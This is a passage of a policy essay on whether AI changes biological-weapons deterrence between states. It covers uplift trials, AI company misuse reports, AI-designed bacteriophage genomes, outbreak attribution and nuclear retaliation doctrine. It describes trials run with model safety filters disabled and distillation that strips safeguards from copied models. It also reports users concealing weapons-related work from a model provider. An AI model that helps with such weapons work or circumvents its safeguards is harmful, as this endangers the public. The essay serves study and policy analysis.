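Even basic facts about the best-documented programme are uncertain. Wheeler told Nixon that the American stockpiles were "in terms of pounds, not tons", while Pilch and Pomper say that the country had nearly 80 tons. Wheeler may have been counting only weapons for use against people, since the staff summary mentions replacing 16 tons a year of a single agent meant for crops. Estimates of hidden arsenals deserve much less confidence, given how unclear the size of this one is even though its owner gave it up openly.

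There is even less evidence about great powers, because no nuclear power has fought or confronted another that it believed had a reliable biological weapon able to reach its cities. The American officials who came closest to judging such a weapon's value expected retaliation with it to be slow and ineffective. Their reasoning supports relying on nuclear weapons instead, but it rested partly on the technical limits of the biological weapons they had in 1969.

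## What AI changes for a state that wants such a weapon

Nixon's officials expected biological retaliation to come too late and have uncertain effects. AI could remove some of the technical limits behind that judgement, but how much it helps depends on the user's existing expertise and resources. A lone attacker has little training, no proper laboratory and no colleagues. A weak state has money, buildings and some trained scientists, though perhaps none in the right field. A great power already employs expert biologists. The uplift from an AI system, meaning the capability it adds, might therefore be large for a lone attacker and negligible for a great power. The reverse could be true if the system is better at new research than at teaching beginners.

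Most published tests measure how much AI would help a lone attacker. AI companies run them to decide whether a model is safe to release, and they mainly worry that the model will enable someone to make a weapon who couldn't otherwise. These tests are also fairly easy to design, because researchers can give some volunteers an AI model and the rest only a search engine, but nobody can run that experiment on national weapons programmes. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that much of the key evidence on this subject is confidential and that rules often prohibit testing.

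### What the trials found

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial in a real laboratory, held in the summer of 2025. In the trial, 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that resemble part of the work of making a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

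The trial had only nine successes, so it could easily have missed a real effect. The results were compatible with anything from AI cutting the chance of success by three-quarters to AI more than doubling it. The group with AI was ahead on 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In an analysis added afterwards, the researchers pooled all five tasks and estimated a typical improvement of about 1.4 times, although the plausible range included no improvement. The models often gave wrong answers on one of the harder tasks, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

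The effect was much larger for work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on difficult biology problems from eight sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI. Models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices probably weren't using the models as well as they could have.

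More recent trials have mostly tested planning. According to the Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026), people with modest scientific backgrounds wrote significantly stronger plans for acquiring a biological weapon when they had a leading model. In November, Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) described a small trial in which novices planned how to make a dangerous virus, using either an early version of the company's Beam model or Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Graders checked the plans for 14 things a workable plan would need. The result was not statistically significant, and nobody tried the plans in a laboratory. The trial compared the models only with each other, so it can't show how much either adds to an internet search. Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

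### The dispute over hands-on skill

Sceptics have long argued that a lack of information is not what stops people from making biological weapons. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) concluded that the public models of the time did not meaningfully increase the risk beyond that already posed by the internet. It added that information is only part of what an attack requires, because someone must also test and release a physical agent before anyone is harmed. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Cross and Carus make related points about organisation and experience. Much of the skill involved is tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and find hard to write down.

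*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, that models are "already capable of guiding motivated users" to develop biological weapons. It proposes testing whether a model can guide someone through each element that a project needs to succeed. If those elements can be put into words, a patient user can get them from a model, and less of the knowledge may be tacit than sceptics suppose.

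Evidence since then has gone against one half of the sceptics' case and partly supported the other. Novices with AI did so much better on Zhang and colleagues' problems that it is no longer plausible that models add little to an internet search. But 73 of the 77 novices with AI in Hong and colleagues' trial failed to complete the core laboratory tasks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, likewise finds that tacit knowledge and experimental skill remain significant barriers for non-experts. However, the laboratory trial is weak evidence about what a determined person could do with the models of December 2026, because it used models that are now more than a year old and its participants had no stronger motive than finishing a study.

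The dispute matters less for governments than it seems to, because they can hire people who already have the skill. The Soviet programme had tens of thousands of employees, so a shortage of trained staff can't have been the main reason it failed to produce the new agents it wanted. More likely, its scientists lacked knowledge that nobody had at the time, or its managers used them poorly. AI could plausibly help with the missing knowledge, but it is harder to see how it would fix a secretive bureaucracy whose directors mislead their own leaders.

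### From novices to governments

The trials leave out most of what a government would bring to the work. Hong and colleagues' participants worked alone, had no teacher, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. A state could give a team years, supervisors and repeated attempts, so the 5 percent completion rate is almost no guide to a state's chances. On one task, Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that biology experience changed how much AI helped, but nearly everyone in the trial was close to the bottom of the experience scale.

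A weak state probably has the most to gain from AI. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge, and a country with competent microbiologists but no weapons specialists is in roughly that position.

Some invented numbers illustrate why. Suppose that success requires both a sound scientific plan and competent laboratory work. A lone attacker has a 10 percent chance of getting the plan right and a 5 percent chance of carrying it out, which gives a 0.5 percent chance of success. If AI raises these chances to 40 and 7 percent, the chance of success rises to 2.8 percent. A weak state with hired technicians starts at 40 percent for the plan and 60 percent for the laboratory work, or 24 percent overall. If AI raises the plan to 90 percent and leaves the laboratory work unchanged, the total is 54 percent. A great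 power that starts at 95 percent on both already has a 90 percent chance, and a perfect plan would add only about 5 points. The lone attacker's chance grows more than fivefold, which is the kind of result that trials are designed to detect, but that is a gain of only 2.3 percentage points, compared with 30 for the weak state.

This calculation is about weapons that somebody already knows how to make. A great power would care more about whether AI could help it make a better weapon, and no published trial tests that. *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs* (Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini, 2026) warns that AI could give states more sophisticated or destabilising weapons, but it is a research agenda and does not measure the effect.

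The most relevant public statement comes from the AI developer Anthropic. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that its 2025 models were clearly well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. Anthropic can no longer give that assurance about its current models, and it has restricted a wide range of biological questions on the most capable ones. The company has looked and can't rule out that the models help experts, though this is weaker than a finding that they do. In a separate risk report, Anthropic treats the production of novel weapons as a distinct threat.

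### Viruses designed by AI

The clearest public sign that AI can produce something new in this area came in August 2026. Xinhua's *AI used to design novel bacteriophage genomes in the lab* (2026) reports that a team led by Brian Hie of Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI models to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria and not people, animals or plants. The team generated thousands of candidates, selected nearly 300 and built 285 of them, of which 16 worked. Some of the 16 killed bacteria better than a natural virus did in direct competition, and a mixture of them overcame bacteria that had become resistant to the natural virus. The team's aim was to develop new medical treatments.

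About 6 percent of the designs worked, which is remarkable because nobody had designed a complete genome this way before. The rest failed despite passing computer screening, and the researchers found out which designs worked only by testing them. Testing was easy because the targets were bacteria in a laboratory. A bacterial infection in a dish is also far easier to predict than the spread of a disease through a human population.

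In a commentary published with the study, Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University called for laws requiring companies to screen orders for synthetic genetic material. Screening would be a real obstacle for a lone attacker and some weak states, but much less of one for a great power, which could make the material itself.

*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) quotes Steph Guerra, lead author on a RAND report published that month, as saying that "luckily most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". She also said that AI capabilities in biology were advancing very fast.

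### The misuse reports of September 2026

Anthropic's report on misuse also describes five cases of people using its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. As far as Anthropic knows, this is the first such evidence from an AI company. Three cases involved research on viruses and two involved toxins or venoms. The users were working scientists in places where Anthropic does not offer its services, and several of the projects had state support. In one case, researchers who appeared to be civilians were planning work at a military institute. In another, a scientist on a national programme asked Claude, Anthropic's model, to keep the agents' identities vague in progress reports.

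These cases resemble a state with its own experts more closely than any trial does, but they are poor evidence of how much AI helped. In one case, Anthropic's safeguards had limited the researcher to its weakest models, and the company judged the uplift to be mainly clerical. In another, Claude drafted an entire grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design. That saves an expert considerable time, but the expert still has to do the experiments.

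The cases are also poor evidence that anyone was building a weapon. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm. When it examined 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before publication, went much further. In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, he called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. Weber may have had good reasons, but the published details do not establish that the scientists were developing weapons. Nathan Paxton, in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump-Xi Summit*, points out that the use of a biological tool reveals almost nothing about the user's intent, and how a rival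 government would interpret such ambiguous activity is a separate problem.

The Google Threat Intelligence Group also published a report the same month, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). By Paxton's account, it included a user who was trying to create a guide to developing a biological weapon. The intent is much clearer here, but there was only one such user, and a guide alone is far from enough to produce a weapon.

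The two reports together show that scientists in state-supported programmes want access to the best models, even when they have to hide who they are to get it. They do not show that any state has used AI to obtain a biological weapon, and Anthropic says that its cases are not evidence of an imminent threat.

### Cost and expertise

A state that wants a biological deterrent has historically faced five obstacles: cost, expertise, unpredictable effects, blowback and secrecy. AI probably lowers the cost, though the evidence is limited. It can replace some of the labour of reading, planning and analysis, as the grant application suggests. It could save far more if it helped a programme avoid dead ends, since much of the Soviet spending went on work that failed. But a military programme must also pay for secure buildings, delivery systems and trained units, which an AI model doesn't provide. Cost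 may not have been what stopped many states anyway. Paxton describes the weapons as already cheap to produce, and Poor Toulabi found that a country's wealth made little difference to whether it sought them.

The evidence that AI helps is strongest for expertise. AI clearly reduces the expertise novices need for work on a computer, and probably reduces somewhat the expertise they need in a laboratory. It is reasonable to infer that the same holds for a weak state, because its scientists can do the physical work and mainly need help with unfamiliar science. For a great power, AI is more likely to speed up research than to supply missing skills, and nobody has published a measurement of the speedup.

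Military organisation requires a different kind of expertise. The state has to write doctrine, guard the weapons, maintain them for years and make sure that an order to use them arrives and is genuine. The published trials don't test any of this, and a model that excels at biology might help very little with it.

### Unpredictable effects

AI has so far left this obstacle mostly in place. A government can now do more design and analysis on a computer, and better disease models could narrow the range of likely outcomes. But it would still have to check the predictions against real results, and Furmanski's objection about the ethics of human testing still applies. Even a government that ignored ethics would struggle to test how a disease spreads through a city without causing an outbreak.

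A newly designed agent may be even harder to predict than an old one, because it has never infected anyone and there are no records of past epidemics to study, as there are for natural diseases. A state that used AI to make its weapon more powerful could therefore be less able to predict the weapon's effects.

To deter an enemy, a state must also convince it that the weapon works. A nuclear test convinced foreign governments as well as the one that carried it out. Even an accurate computer prediction would convince a rival only if the rival could check it, and the owner could hardly hand over the design. No public evidence yet supports Biberman's 2021 forecast that new technology would make the effects "assured".

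A related weakness is that biological weapons act slowly. AI could shorten the time a government needs to prepare its retaliation, perhaps by a lot, but infected people would still take days to fall ill. In September 2026, Paxton still described biological weapons as operationally unpredictable and slow.

### Blowback

AI could reduce blowback or make it worse, and no published trial indicates which. A state can already avoid most blowback by choosing an agent that does not spread from person to person. Both of Anthropic's toxin cases concerned substances of this kind, so AI research of this type is under way, whatever its purpose. But such a weapon harms only the people it reaches directly, so a state that wants to deter an enemy by threatening its whole country still needs large quantities and reliable delivery.

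A government developing a contagious agent might hope that AI would help it produce a vaccine for its own people first, although preparations on that scale would be hard to hide. If the vaccine failed, or the agent changed as it spread, a newly designed disease could do that state more harm than a known one, because no treatment would be ready. Success in designing such a disease would also make the laboratory accidents Shulman describes more dangerous.

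Government planners have begun to take this possibility seriously. For *Infinite Potential*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran ten exercises with 119 officials, analysts and other experts. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus was accidentally released and caused a pandemic while several states and other groups raced to acquire similar weapons. The organisers wrote the race into the scenario, so it is not evidence that states would behave this way.

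### Secrecy

AI should make a weapons programme easier to hide, because a programme with fewer people leaves fewer traces. But a government that relies on a foreign company's model takes a new risk. The company may be able to see its scientists' work far more closely than any intelligence agency could see into a Soviet institute in 1980. Anthropic says researchers inadvertently disclosed secrets to it, and that it learned about some projects from drafts and progress reports they asked Claude to help write.

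A state that runs its own model on its own computers avoids monitoring by an outside provider. In a case involving conventional weapons, Anthropic found a Chinese defence researcher using a model hosted on an internal network alongside Claude. Anthropic also says that seven Chinese laboratories have tried to copy its models' abilities by training their own models on Claude's answers, and that the copies do not inherit the safeguards. A great power with a strong AI industry can therefore expect AI to help it keep a programme secret. A weak state may have to choose between a less capable model that it controls and a better one whose use somebody else can monitor. The evidence for both effects is reasonable but indirect, since none of the cases is a confirmed weapons programme.

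Better secrecy does not help a deterrent, however, as Iraq's hidden reserve showed in 1991, and AI does not remove the treaty ban that keeps owners from announcing their weapons. AI might weaken Koblentz's other objection, that a credible threat reveals too much about the weapon, because rivals would find it plausible that a state with a strong AI industry had many different agents, though such a state could also bluff more easily.

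### Cheap weapons and assured retaliation

If AI made biological weapons cheap, a state could at least have more of them, as Van Evera recommends for nuclear arsenals. In the baseline example of retaliation with a biological weapon, the weapon had a 40 percent chance of surviving and arriving and a 30 percent chance of getting past the defences, or 12 percent overall. With five weapons that succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one gets through is

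1 − 0.88⁵ ≈ 47%

This raises p, the overall chance of retaliation, from 3 percent to about 12 percent. In the example where the attack is hard to attribute, p rises from 0.3 percent to about 1.2 percent, just above the 1 percent needed to deter the attacker. Low cost could therefore determine whether an attacker is deterred in a close case.

But five biological weapons are much less independent than five missiles in separate silos. If they all use the same untested design, they may all fail for the same reason, and a vaccine that works against one would work against the others. In that case p stays the same. A state could use AI to develop five different agents instead, but then it would have to get five designs right without being able to test any of them properly.

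Even if the state had unlimited weapons that always worked, its leaders would still have to identify the attacker and decide to retaliate. In the baseline, each of those steps has a 50 percent chance, so p cannot exceed 25 percent. If the chance of identifying the attacker is only 5 percent, p cannot exceed 2.5 percent.

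## Whether an attacker could be identified and punished

Identifying an attacker takes minutes after a missile launch, but it can take years after an outbreak. The affected country has to notice the disease, work out whether it is natural, accidental or deliberate, and find out who was responsible. Even then, its leaders may be unwilling to punish the culprit.

### How investigators trace an outbreak

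Pilch and Pomper expect a government to learn of an attack either when a detector picks up the agent or, more probably, when people or animals start falling ill. The BioWatch system has such detectors in more than 30 American cities. Detectors often give false alarms because they react to microbes that occur naturally in the environment. Even a correct alarm comes late, and Mauroni (2021), in *Addressing Biocrises After COVID-19*, says that "early warning" means 24 to 48 hours after the release.

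Without an alarm or a tip-off, few people would suspect an attack at first, so the investigation would start like that of any other outbreak. Epidemiologists interview patients to establish who fell ill, with what, where and when. Then they look for a natural route from animals to people. For example, a town may have expanded into a forest, or unusual weather may have increased the number of local ticks. Investigators become more suspicious if they find no such route, if the disease is new to the area, or if the symptoms suggest that patients caught it in an unusual way.

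The agent's genome also provides evidence. Viruses accumulate mutations as they spread, so scientists can compare a new sample with known strains to estimate where and when it has been circulating. If the sample is almost identical to a much older strain, it may have been stored in a freezer for years, which points to a laboratory but does not distinguish an accident from an attack. Retesting old samples can also change estimates of when and where a virus was spreading. French doctors retested a sample from a patient who had been ill in December 2019 and found the COVID-19 virus, making the case earlier than any then known outside China.

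To trace an outbreak to an attacker, investigators need early samples, a clear record of how the disease spread, and reference material for comparison, according to *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026). They also need police work and intelligence about who had the means and a motive. The public health response and the criminal investigation can conflict, because health officials want to share samples widely to save lives, while the police want to preserve them as evidence. In 2022 the US government set a goal of characterising a biological threat within a week of obtaining a suitable sample, but investigators can identify the agent and still be far from knowing who released it.

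### Two hard cases

The FBI took until 2008 to name Bruce Ivins as the culprit in the 2001 anthrax letters, although the case should have been fairly easy. The attack was obviously deliberate, the letters were physical evidence, and the investigators were working in their own country. Ivins worked for the American government, so quick retaliation against a foreign suspect would have hit an innocent country.

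An outbreak can also be hard to trace because the government of the country where it begins controls much of the evidence and may not want the answer known. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues describe the origin of COVID-19 as still contested more than six years later, even though the whole world was looking for answers. The World Health Organization largely failed to obtain early samples and data from China, and in 2021 it set up a scientific group to advise on the origins of new diseases. The Soviet Union hid the cause of the 1979 anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk, and Sherwood-Randall and colleagues say it took nearly twenty years to establish.

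COVID-19 may therefore be too pessimistic a guide to an attack on a great power's own territory, where the victim would hold the first samples and could question the first patients. It is a better guide to an attack that begins in a third country. The United Nations has had a procedure since 1987 for investigating alleged chemical and biological attacks, but has never used it for a biological one. The procedure is meant for events that already look deliberate, so it is poorly suited to an unexplained outbreak.

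### What AI forensics has achieved

Scientists who alter an organism's DNA tend to favour certain components and ways of joining them. An AI system can learn these habits from sequences whose makers are known, then guess who made a new one. In a 2020 contest, the best system picked the right laboratory out of more than 1,300 in 81.9 percent of cases, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Tracing engineered biothreats with AI forensics* (2025). A random guess would be right less than 0.1 percent of the time. In a 2020 study, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology identified the country of origin, out of 33, with over 75 percent accuracy. PlasmidGPT, a model reported in 2026 and trained on more than 153,000 engineered sequences, can also recognise patterns associated with particular laboratories.

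These results are impressive, but tracing an attack would be much harder. The sequences were plasmids, small DNA molecules from bacteria that laboratories use routinely, and they came from a well-kept academic collection. Investigators of an attack might have only damaged or incomplete samples. They would first have to establish that someone had altered the agent, and some alterations leave no detectable trace. Too few public examples of engineered pathogens exist to train a reliable system.

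The biggest gap is that a system can name only laboratories whose work is in its training data. Those that handle the most dangerous pathogens are largely missing, and a secret military laboratory would almost certainly be missing too. If there were an even chance that the guilty laboratory was in the data, and the system kept its 82 percent accuracy when it was, the system would be right only 41 percent of the time. If it always gave an answer, it would name an innocent laboratory the other 59 percent of the time.

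Identifying the country may be easier, because a secret laboratory probably shares some methods with laboratories that operate openly in the same country. Knowing the country would be enough for deterrence between states. But at 75 percent accuracy, one accusation in four would be against the wrong country, and that error rate is far too high to justify a war. It is also unclear how well these techniques work on an agent designed entirely by AI, or whether AI could help someone disguise a laboratory's usual methods.

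As of August 2026, Sherwood-Randall and colleagues found that AI research had not yet produced an effective national attribution system for the United States. FELIX, an American intelligence research programme, had shown that engineered organisms could be matched to laboratories, but nobody had turned it into a working service. The government had also weakened the disease monitoring that attribution depends on. In 2025 it withdrew $11.4 billion from state and local public health, although a court blocked some of the cuts. The Atlantic Council's biodefence commission called in July 2026 for more investment in forensics and attribution.

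Genetic evidence alone would probably never establish who carried out an attack. When the suspect is a great power, other intelligence, such as a defector's testimony or an AI company's records, may well matter more.

### How much attribution could deter

Gregory Lewis, who used to lead a biosecurity research group at Oxford, estimates in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's collection that effective attribution would reduce biological weapons activity worldwide by 10 to 25 percent. He guesses that the prospect of a covert attack accounts for about half of the motive for seeking the weapons, and that attribution could remove at most half of that, which gives the upper figure. Attribution would not deter an attacker who doesn't mind being identified. Lewis thinks better intelligence on secret programmes would have a greater effect, because it could also expose a state that was secretly building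 a weapon it planned to reveal later.

These are one expert's rough judgements, and they cover all states. The effect on great powers could be larger, since they have more to lose from exposure.

Imperfect attribution can still be useful. An attacker who is unsure which traces investigators can analyse has to guard against all of them, which raises the cost of the programme and may force it to accept a less effective weapon. Lewis compares this with nuclear deterrence, where governments demonstrate a general capability and keep the details secret. But a government that keeps its forensic methods secret will find it harder to convince other countries that its accusations are true.

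A great power has less need for evidence it can show to others, because it can act once its own leaders are convinced. A weaker state may need such evidence to persuade allies or the United Nations to punish the attacker for it.

### How AI could muddy the evidence

A sophisticated attacker could plant genetic clues that point to someone else. DiEuliis, Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, warn that AI could also generate false health data to hide where an outbreak started or to fake one. A government could use such data to accuse a rival of violating the Biological Weapons Convention. The resulting doubt would make it harder for military leaders to decide on a proportionate response.

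DiEuliis and colleagues describe possibilities and give no actual cases. But governments have made false accusations for decades without AI. North Korea falsely accused the United States of using biological weapons in the Korean War, and Siegmann notes that independent experts have debunked Russian claims about American and Ukrainian programmes.

AI will probably be more useful for creating doubt about who was responsible than for framing an innocent country. A forger needs the genetic evidence, hospital records and intelligence to be consistent, while a guilty state can create doubt with a few plausible alternative explanations. Intelligence agencies with their own samples may recognize that these are false, but the allied governments and voters whose support leaders need for a severe response may not.

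Forensic systems can mislead investigators even when nobody has tampered with them. Most don't show how they reached a result, so an investigator may not notice that one has linked a sample to a laboratory because of DNA that is actually common contamination. PlasmidHawk, a system from Rice University, avoids part of this problem by showing which DNA fragments led to its result, and it is nearly as accurate as the best systems. A foreign government would have more reason to believe evidence that its own scientists could check.

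### What the nuclear powers have said

If the victim identified the attacker, it could respond with sanctions, prosecutions, conventional strikes or nuclear weapons. Until Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, the United States could also have responded with its own. Mauroni says that it has since relied on the option of nuclear retaliation. Pilch, Pomper and Siegmann describe other nuclear powers' statements on retaliation.

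| Country | Statement | Position on a biological attack |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Nuclear Posture Review, 2018 | Would consider nuclear use only in "extreme circumstances", which could include a major non-nuclear attack on civilians or infrastructure |
| Russia | Principles of nuclear deterrence, June 2020 | Could use nuclear weapons if an adversary used any weapon of mass destruction against Russia or its allies |
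| China | No-first-use pledge, as of October 2020 | Would not use nuclear weapons first, with no exception for biological attacks |
| Britain | Integrated Review, 2021 | Promises not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members of the Nonproliferation Treaty, but may reconsider if biological threats make it necessary |
| India | Nuclear doctrine, 2003 | Keeps the option of nuclear retaliation for a major biological attack |

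In November 2024, Siegmann still counted the United States, Russia, Britain and France among the countries that reserve the right to use nuclear weapons to deter non-nuclear strategic attacks.

American promises of restraint have never covered the other great powers. In 2010 the Obama administration pledged not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states that complied with the Nonproliferation Treaty, but it reserved the right to revise the pledge if biological weapons became more dangerous. For countries with nuclear weapons, it said there was still "a narrow range of contingencies" in which American nuclear weapons might deter a conventional, chemical or biological attack.

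China's pledge is the clearest of these statements, but rivals may not believe it. Pilch and Pomper reported in 2020 that China was building a larger and more varied arsenal, that its military experts were debating exceptions to the pledge, and that foreigners increasingly doubted it. An attacker who relied on the pledge would take an enormous risk.

American policy is now less clear. The government completed its last formal Nuclear Posture Review in 2022, according to the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026), and in 2026 the Pentagon began a less formal "nuclear strategy review" instead. Elbridge Colby, who leads the review, reportedly wants more credible options for using tactical nuclear weapons in regional wars. He has said the review "is not designed to be a public-facing review", according to nuclear-news' *Pentagon's secret plan* (2026),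 a repost of an opinion article critical of the plan. A rival may therefore have to guess whether the new strategy covers biological attacks.

### Calculated ambiguity

Governments often deliberately leave unclear how they would respond to a chemical or biological attack. Under a policy of calculated ambiguity, a state neither promises nor rules out nuclear retaliation. Before the 1991 Gulf War, for example, the United States hinted that it might retaliate with nuclear weapons if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons against American forces.

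If a president made a firm threat and an attack came anyway, he or she would have to either start a nuclear war or back down in public. An enemy might also infer from a firm threat that any attack below the stated threshold was safe. A vague threat avoids both problems, and it may be enough to deter an attack because the possible punishment is so severe. But an attacker can interpret the vagueness as reluctance.

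Here is an example, with invented numbers, of how the nuclear option affects deterrence. Suppose a victim that has identified its attacker has a 10 percent chance of replying with nuclear weapons, which would inflict a loss of 1,000, and a 60 percent chance of replying conventionally, which would inflict a loss of 50. The attacker's expected loss if identified is 100 + 30 = 130, so an attacker that stands to gain 10 is deterred if it sees more than about an 8 percent chance of being identified. If the victim has instead ruled out a nuclear reply, and this raises the chance of a conventional one to 90 percent, the expected loss falls to 45 and the attacker is deterred only if it sees more than about a 22 percent chance of being identified.

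The nuclear option therefore helps a lot when the conventional reply is weak. If the conventional reply would inflict a loss of 200 on the attacker, the two thresholds are about 5 and 6 percent, and giving up the nuclear option makes almost no difference. A country with a powerful conventional reply it is willing to use has less need to hint at a nuclear one.

### Do nuclear threats already deter biological attacks?

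There is a reasonable case that the threat of retaliation deters large biological attacks between nuclear powers. No nuclear power is known to have carried out such an attack on another, even though the Soviet Union had a huge biological weapons programme and bitter rivals. Even a small chance of nuclear retaliation could outweigh the gain, and great powers can seldom get what they want anonymously. Mauroni thinks the United States should continue to rely mainly on the threat of punishment, because it can't protect its cities against so many possible agents well enough to convince an enemy that an attack would fail.

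The threat of punishment is most believable against open coercion, because a blackmailer has to identify itself. In March 2026 Robert Kadlec, the Pentagon official responsible for nuclear deterrence and biological defence policy, said the aim was to ensure the United States was never vulnerable to "biological blackmail", according to DVIDS (2026), a military news service.

The case against starts with the same record, because great powers may have held back from using the weapons for other reasons, such as their unreliability or the taboo against them. The Gulf War is not much better evidence. Iraq didn't use its chemical or biological weapons, but it had no nuclear weapons, so the United States could have carried out its threat without suffering nuclear retaliation.

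A president who ordered a nuclear strike on Russia or China would have to expect one in return. He might also be acting months after the attack, when the epidemic was already under control, based on a report that put the probability of guilt at 80 percent. An attacker could reasonably doubt that he would order the strike, especially if the attack had killed thousands of people rather than millions. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues consider both punishment and denial "increasingly insufficient" against biological threats as more actors gain access to the technology.

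Nuclear threats probably deter one great power from openly attacking another's population with disease, because the victim might feel it had little left to lose and retaliate. They are much less likely to deter a covert or limited attack. If AI mainly makes covert attacks easier, it will mostly raise the risk of the attacks that nuclear threats are least likely to deter.

### Would the threat weaken restraint on nuclear use?

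In a European Leadership Network commentary, Siegmann objects to these threats even if they work. She argues that extending nuclear deterrence to biological attacks could further erode the taboo against using nuclear weapons. In her view, Russia's war against Ukraine showed the danger of nuclear blackmail, and Western governments should not copy the tactic. She adds that governments can limit the harm from a biological attack, but nothing can remedy a nuclear one.

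Part of Siegmann's argument comes too late, because such threats already exist. India's dates from 2003, Russia had a similar one in its 2010 military doctrine, and the American one is older than either. To follow her advice, Western governments would have to withdraw an existing threat, which a rival might take as a sign of weakness. She also does not consider how much this would weaken deterrence against an open attack, to which her point about attribution does not apply.

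Her worry about the taboo is still serious, because a government that reserves the right to answer biological attacks with nuclear weapons can falsely claim to have suffered one as an excuse for a nuclear strike. Russia has such a policy and a history of making false accusations about biological weapons. It has not used them to justify a nuclear strike, but the more widely governments accept nuclear retaliation for biological attacks, the more plausible such an excuse would sound.

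The Pentagon has shown interest in tactical nuclear weapons, which could make the threat of retaliation more credible. A president might be more willing to answer a biological attack with a small nuclear strike on a military base than by destroying a city. The Arms Control Association argues that adding such options increases the risk of nuclear war. Both claims could be true, because a threat becomes more credible when leaders are more likely to carry it out.

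### Mistaking a natural outbreak for an attack

In 1942 tularemia, a bacterial disease that people can catch from rodents, broke out among German and Soviet troops during the Battle of Stalingrad. The most widely accepted explanation is that the fighting disrupted the grain harvest, so infected rodents multiplied and the disease spread to both armies. Some former Soviet weapons scientists have claimed that it was a Soviet attack. If the usual explanation is right, war can make natural outbreaks more likely just when each side most suspects the other.

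Such suspicions can also arise outside a world war. When plague broke out in western India in 1994, some people at first suspected bioterrorism. India had not yet declared itself a nuclear power, but its doctrine now allows nuclear retaliation for a major biological attack. Pilch and Pomper add that militants in Kashmir could falsely describe a natural outbreak as an attack, so a third party could try to start a catalytic war without having a weapon. They also expect North Korea to treat a natural outbreak as an attack until someone proves otherwise.

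Even a good test can mislead leaders if real attacks are rare. Suppose that 2 percent of unexplained outbreaks are attacks, and that a test correctly flags 90 percent of attacks but also flags 5 percent of natural outbreaks. Out of 1,000 outbreaks, it would flag 18 of the 20 attacks and 49 of the 980 natural ones. Only 18 of the 67 flagged outbreaks, or 27 percent, would be attacks. But if leaders in a crisis already believed there was a 20 percent chance that an outbreak was an attack, a positive result would raise their estimate to 82 percent. If their initial suspicion came from rumours or forged data, the new estimate would look scientific even though it rested on a mistaken belief.

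Better genetic forensics could increase the risk that a state retaliates for an accident. If an engineered agent leaked from a rival's secret laboratory, scientists could correctly report that it was artificial and perhaps even where it came from, but they could not tell from the genome whether anyone had meant to release it. Leaders could then mistake the genetic evidence for proof of an attack.

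Pilch and Pomper want governments to state how certain they are about an outbreak's origin and to consider that when deciding how to respond. Nuclear powers should have time to be this cautious. Incoming missiles might destroy the forces needed for retaliation, which pushes leaders to decide within minutes. A disease leaves missiles and submarines intact, even if some of their crews fall ill. Waiting is much harder if leaders believe the disease is meant to weaken them before a nuclear strike, because they may fear losing their chance to retaliate.

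## Whether better defences would steady or upset the balance

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which each agreed to leave most of its territory undefended against the other's missiles. The treaty allowed each side two defended sites, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one. Missile defences could lead a country to believe it would survive if it struck first, as McNamara had tried to explain to Kosygin, and the treaty was based on the same reasoning.

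Most writers on biosecurity take the opposite view of vaccines, outbreak detection, masks and clean air. In August 2026 Sherwood-Randall and colleagues proposed that the United States deter biological attacks by making itself harder to hurt. In July the Atlantic Council's biodefence commission had called for investment in AI-enabled disease monitoring, diagnostics and medicines.

Both views can be right, because the two kinds of defence stop different things. A missile shield protects its owner from retaliation, so it lowers pC, the attacker's expected loss in the inequality pC > B. A vaccine mainly protects the victim of an attack, so it lowers B, the attacker's gain. It would protect an attacker only from biological retaliation, and nuclear powers can retaliate with missiles instead. Between nuclear powers, medical defences therefore reduce the gain from attacking and leave the main threat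 of punishment intact.

This changes if a state relies on biological weapons as its deterrent, as Martin expected some small states to do. In the earlier example of a country that is behind in AI and keeps a hidden biological reserve, its rival's vaccines and outbreak detection would weaken that reserve just as missile defences weaken a nuclear force. The country might respond by developing more agents or, in a crisis, by using its existing ones before the defences were ready. People who regard biodefence as purely stabilising are therefore assuming that biological weapons are for attack rather than deterrence. That assumption mostly fits the historical record, but it would become less safe if AI made such weapons more reliable.

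### Defences against one disease and against many

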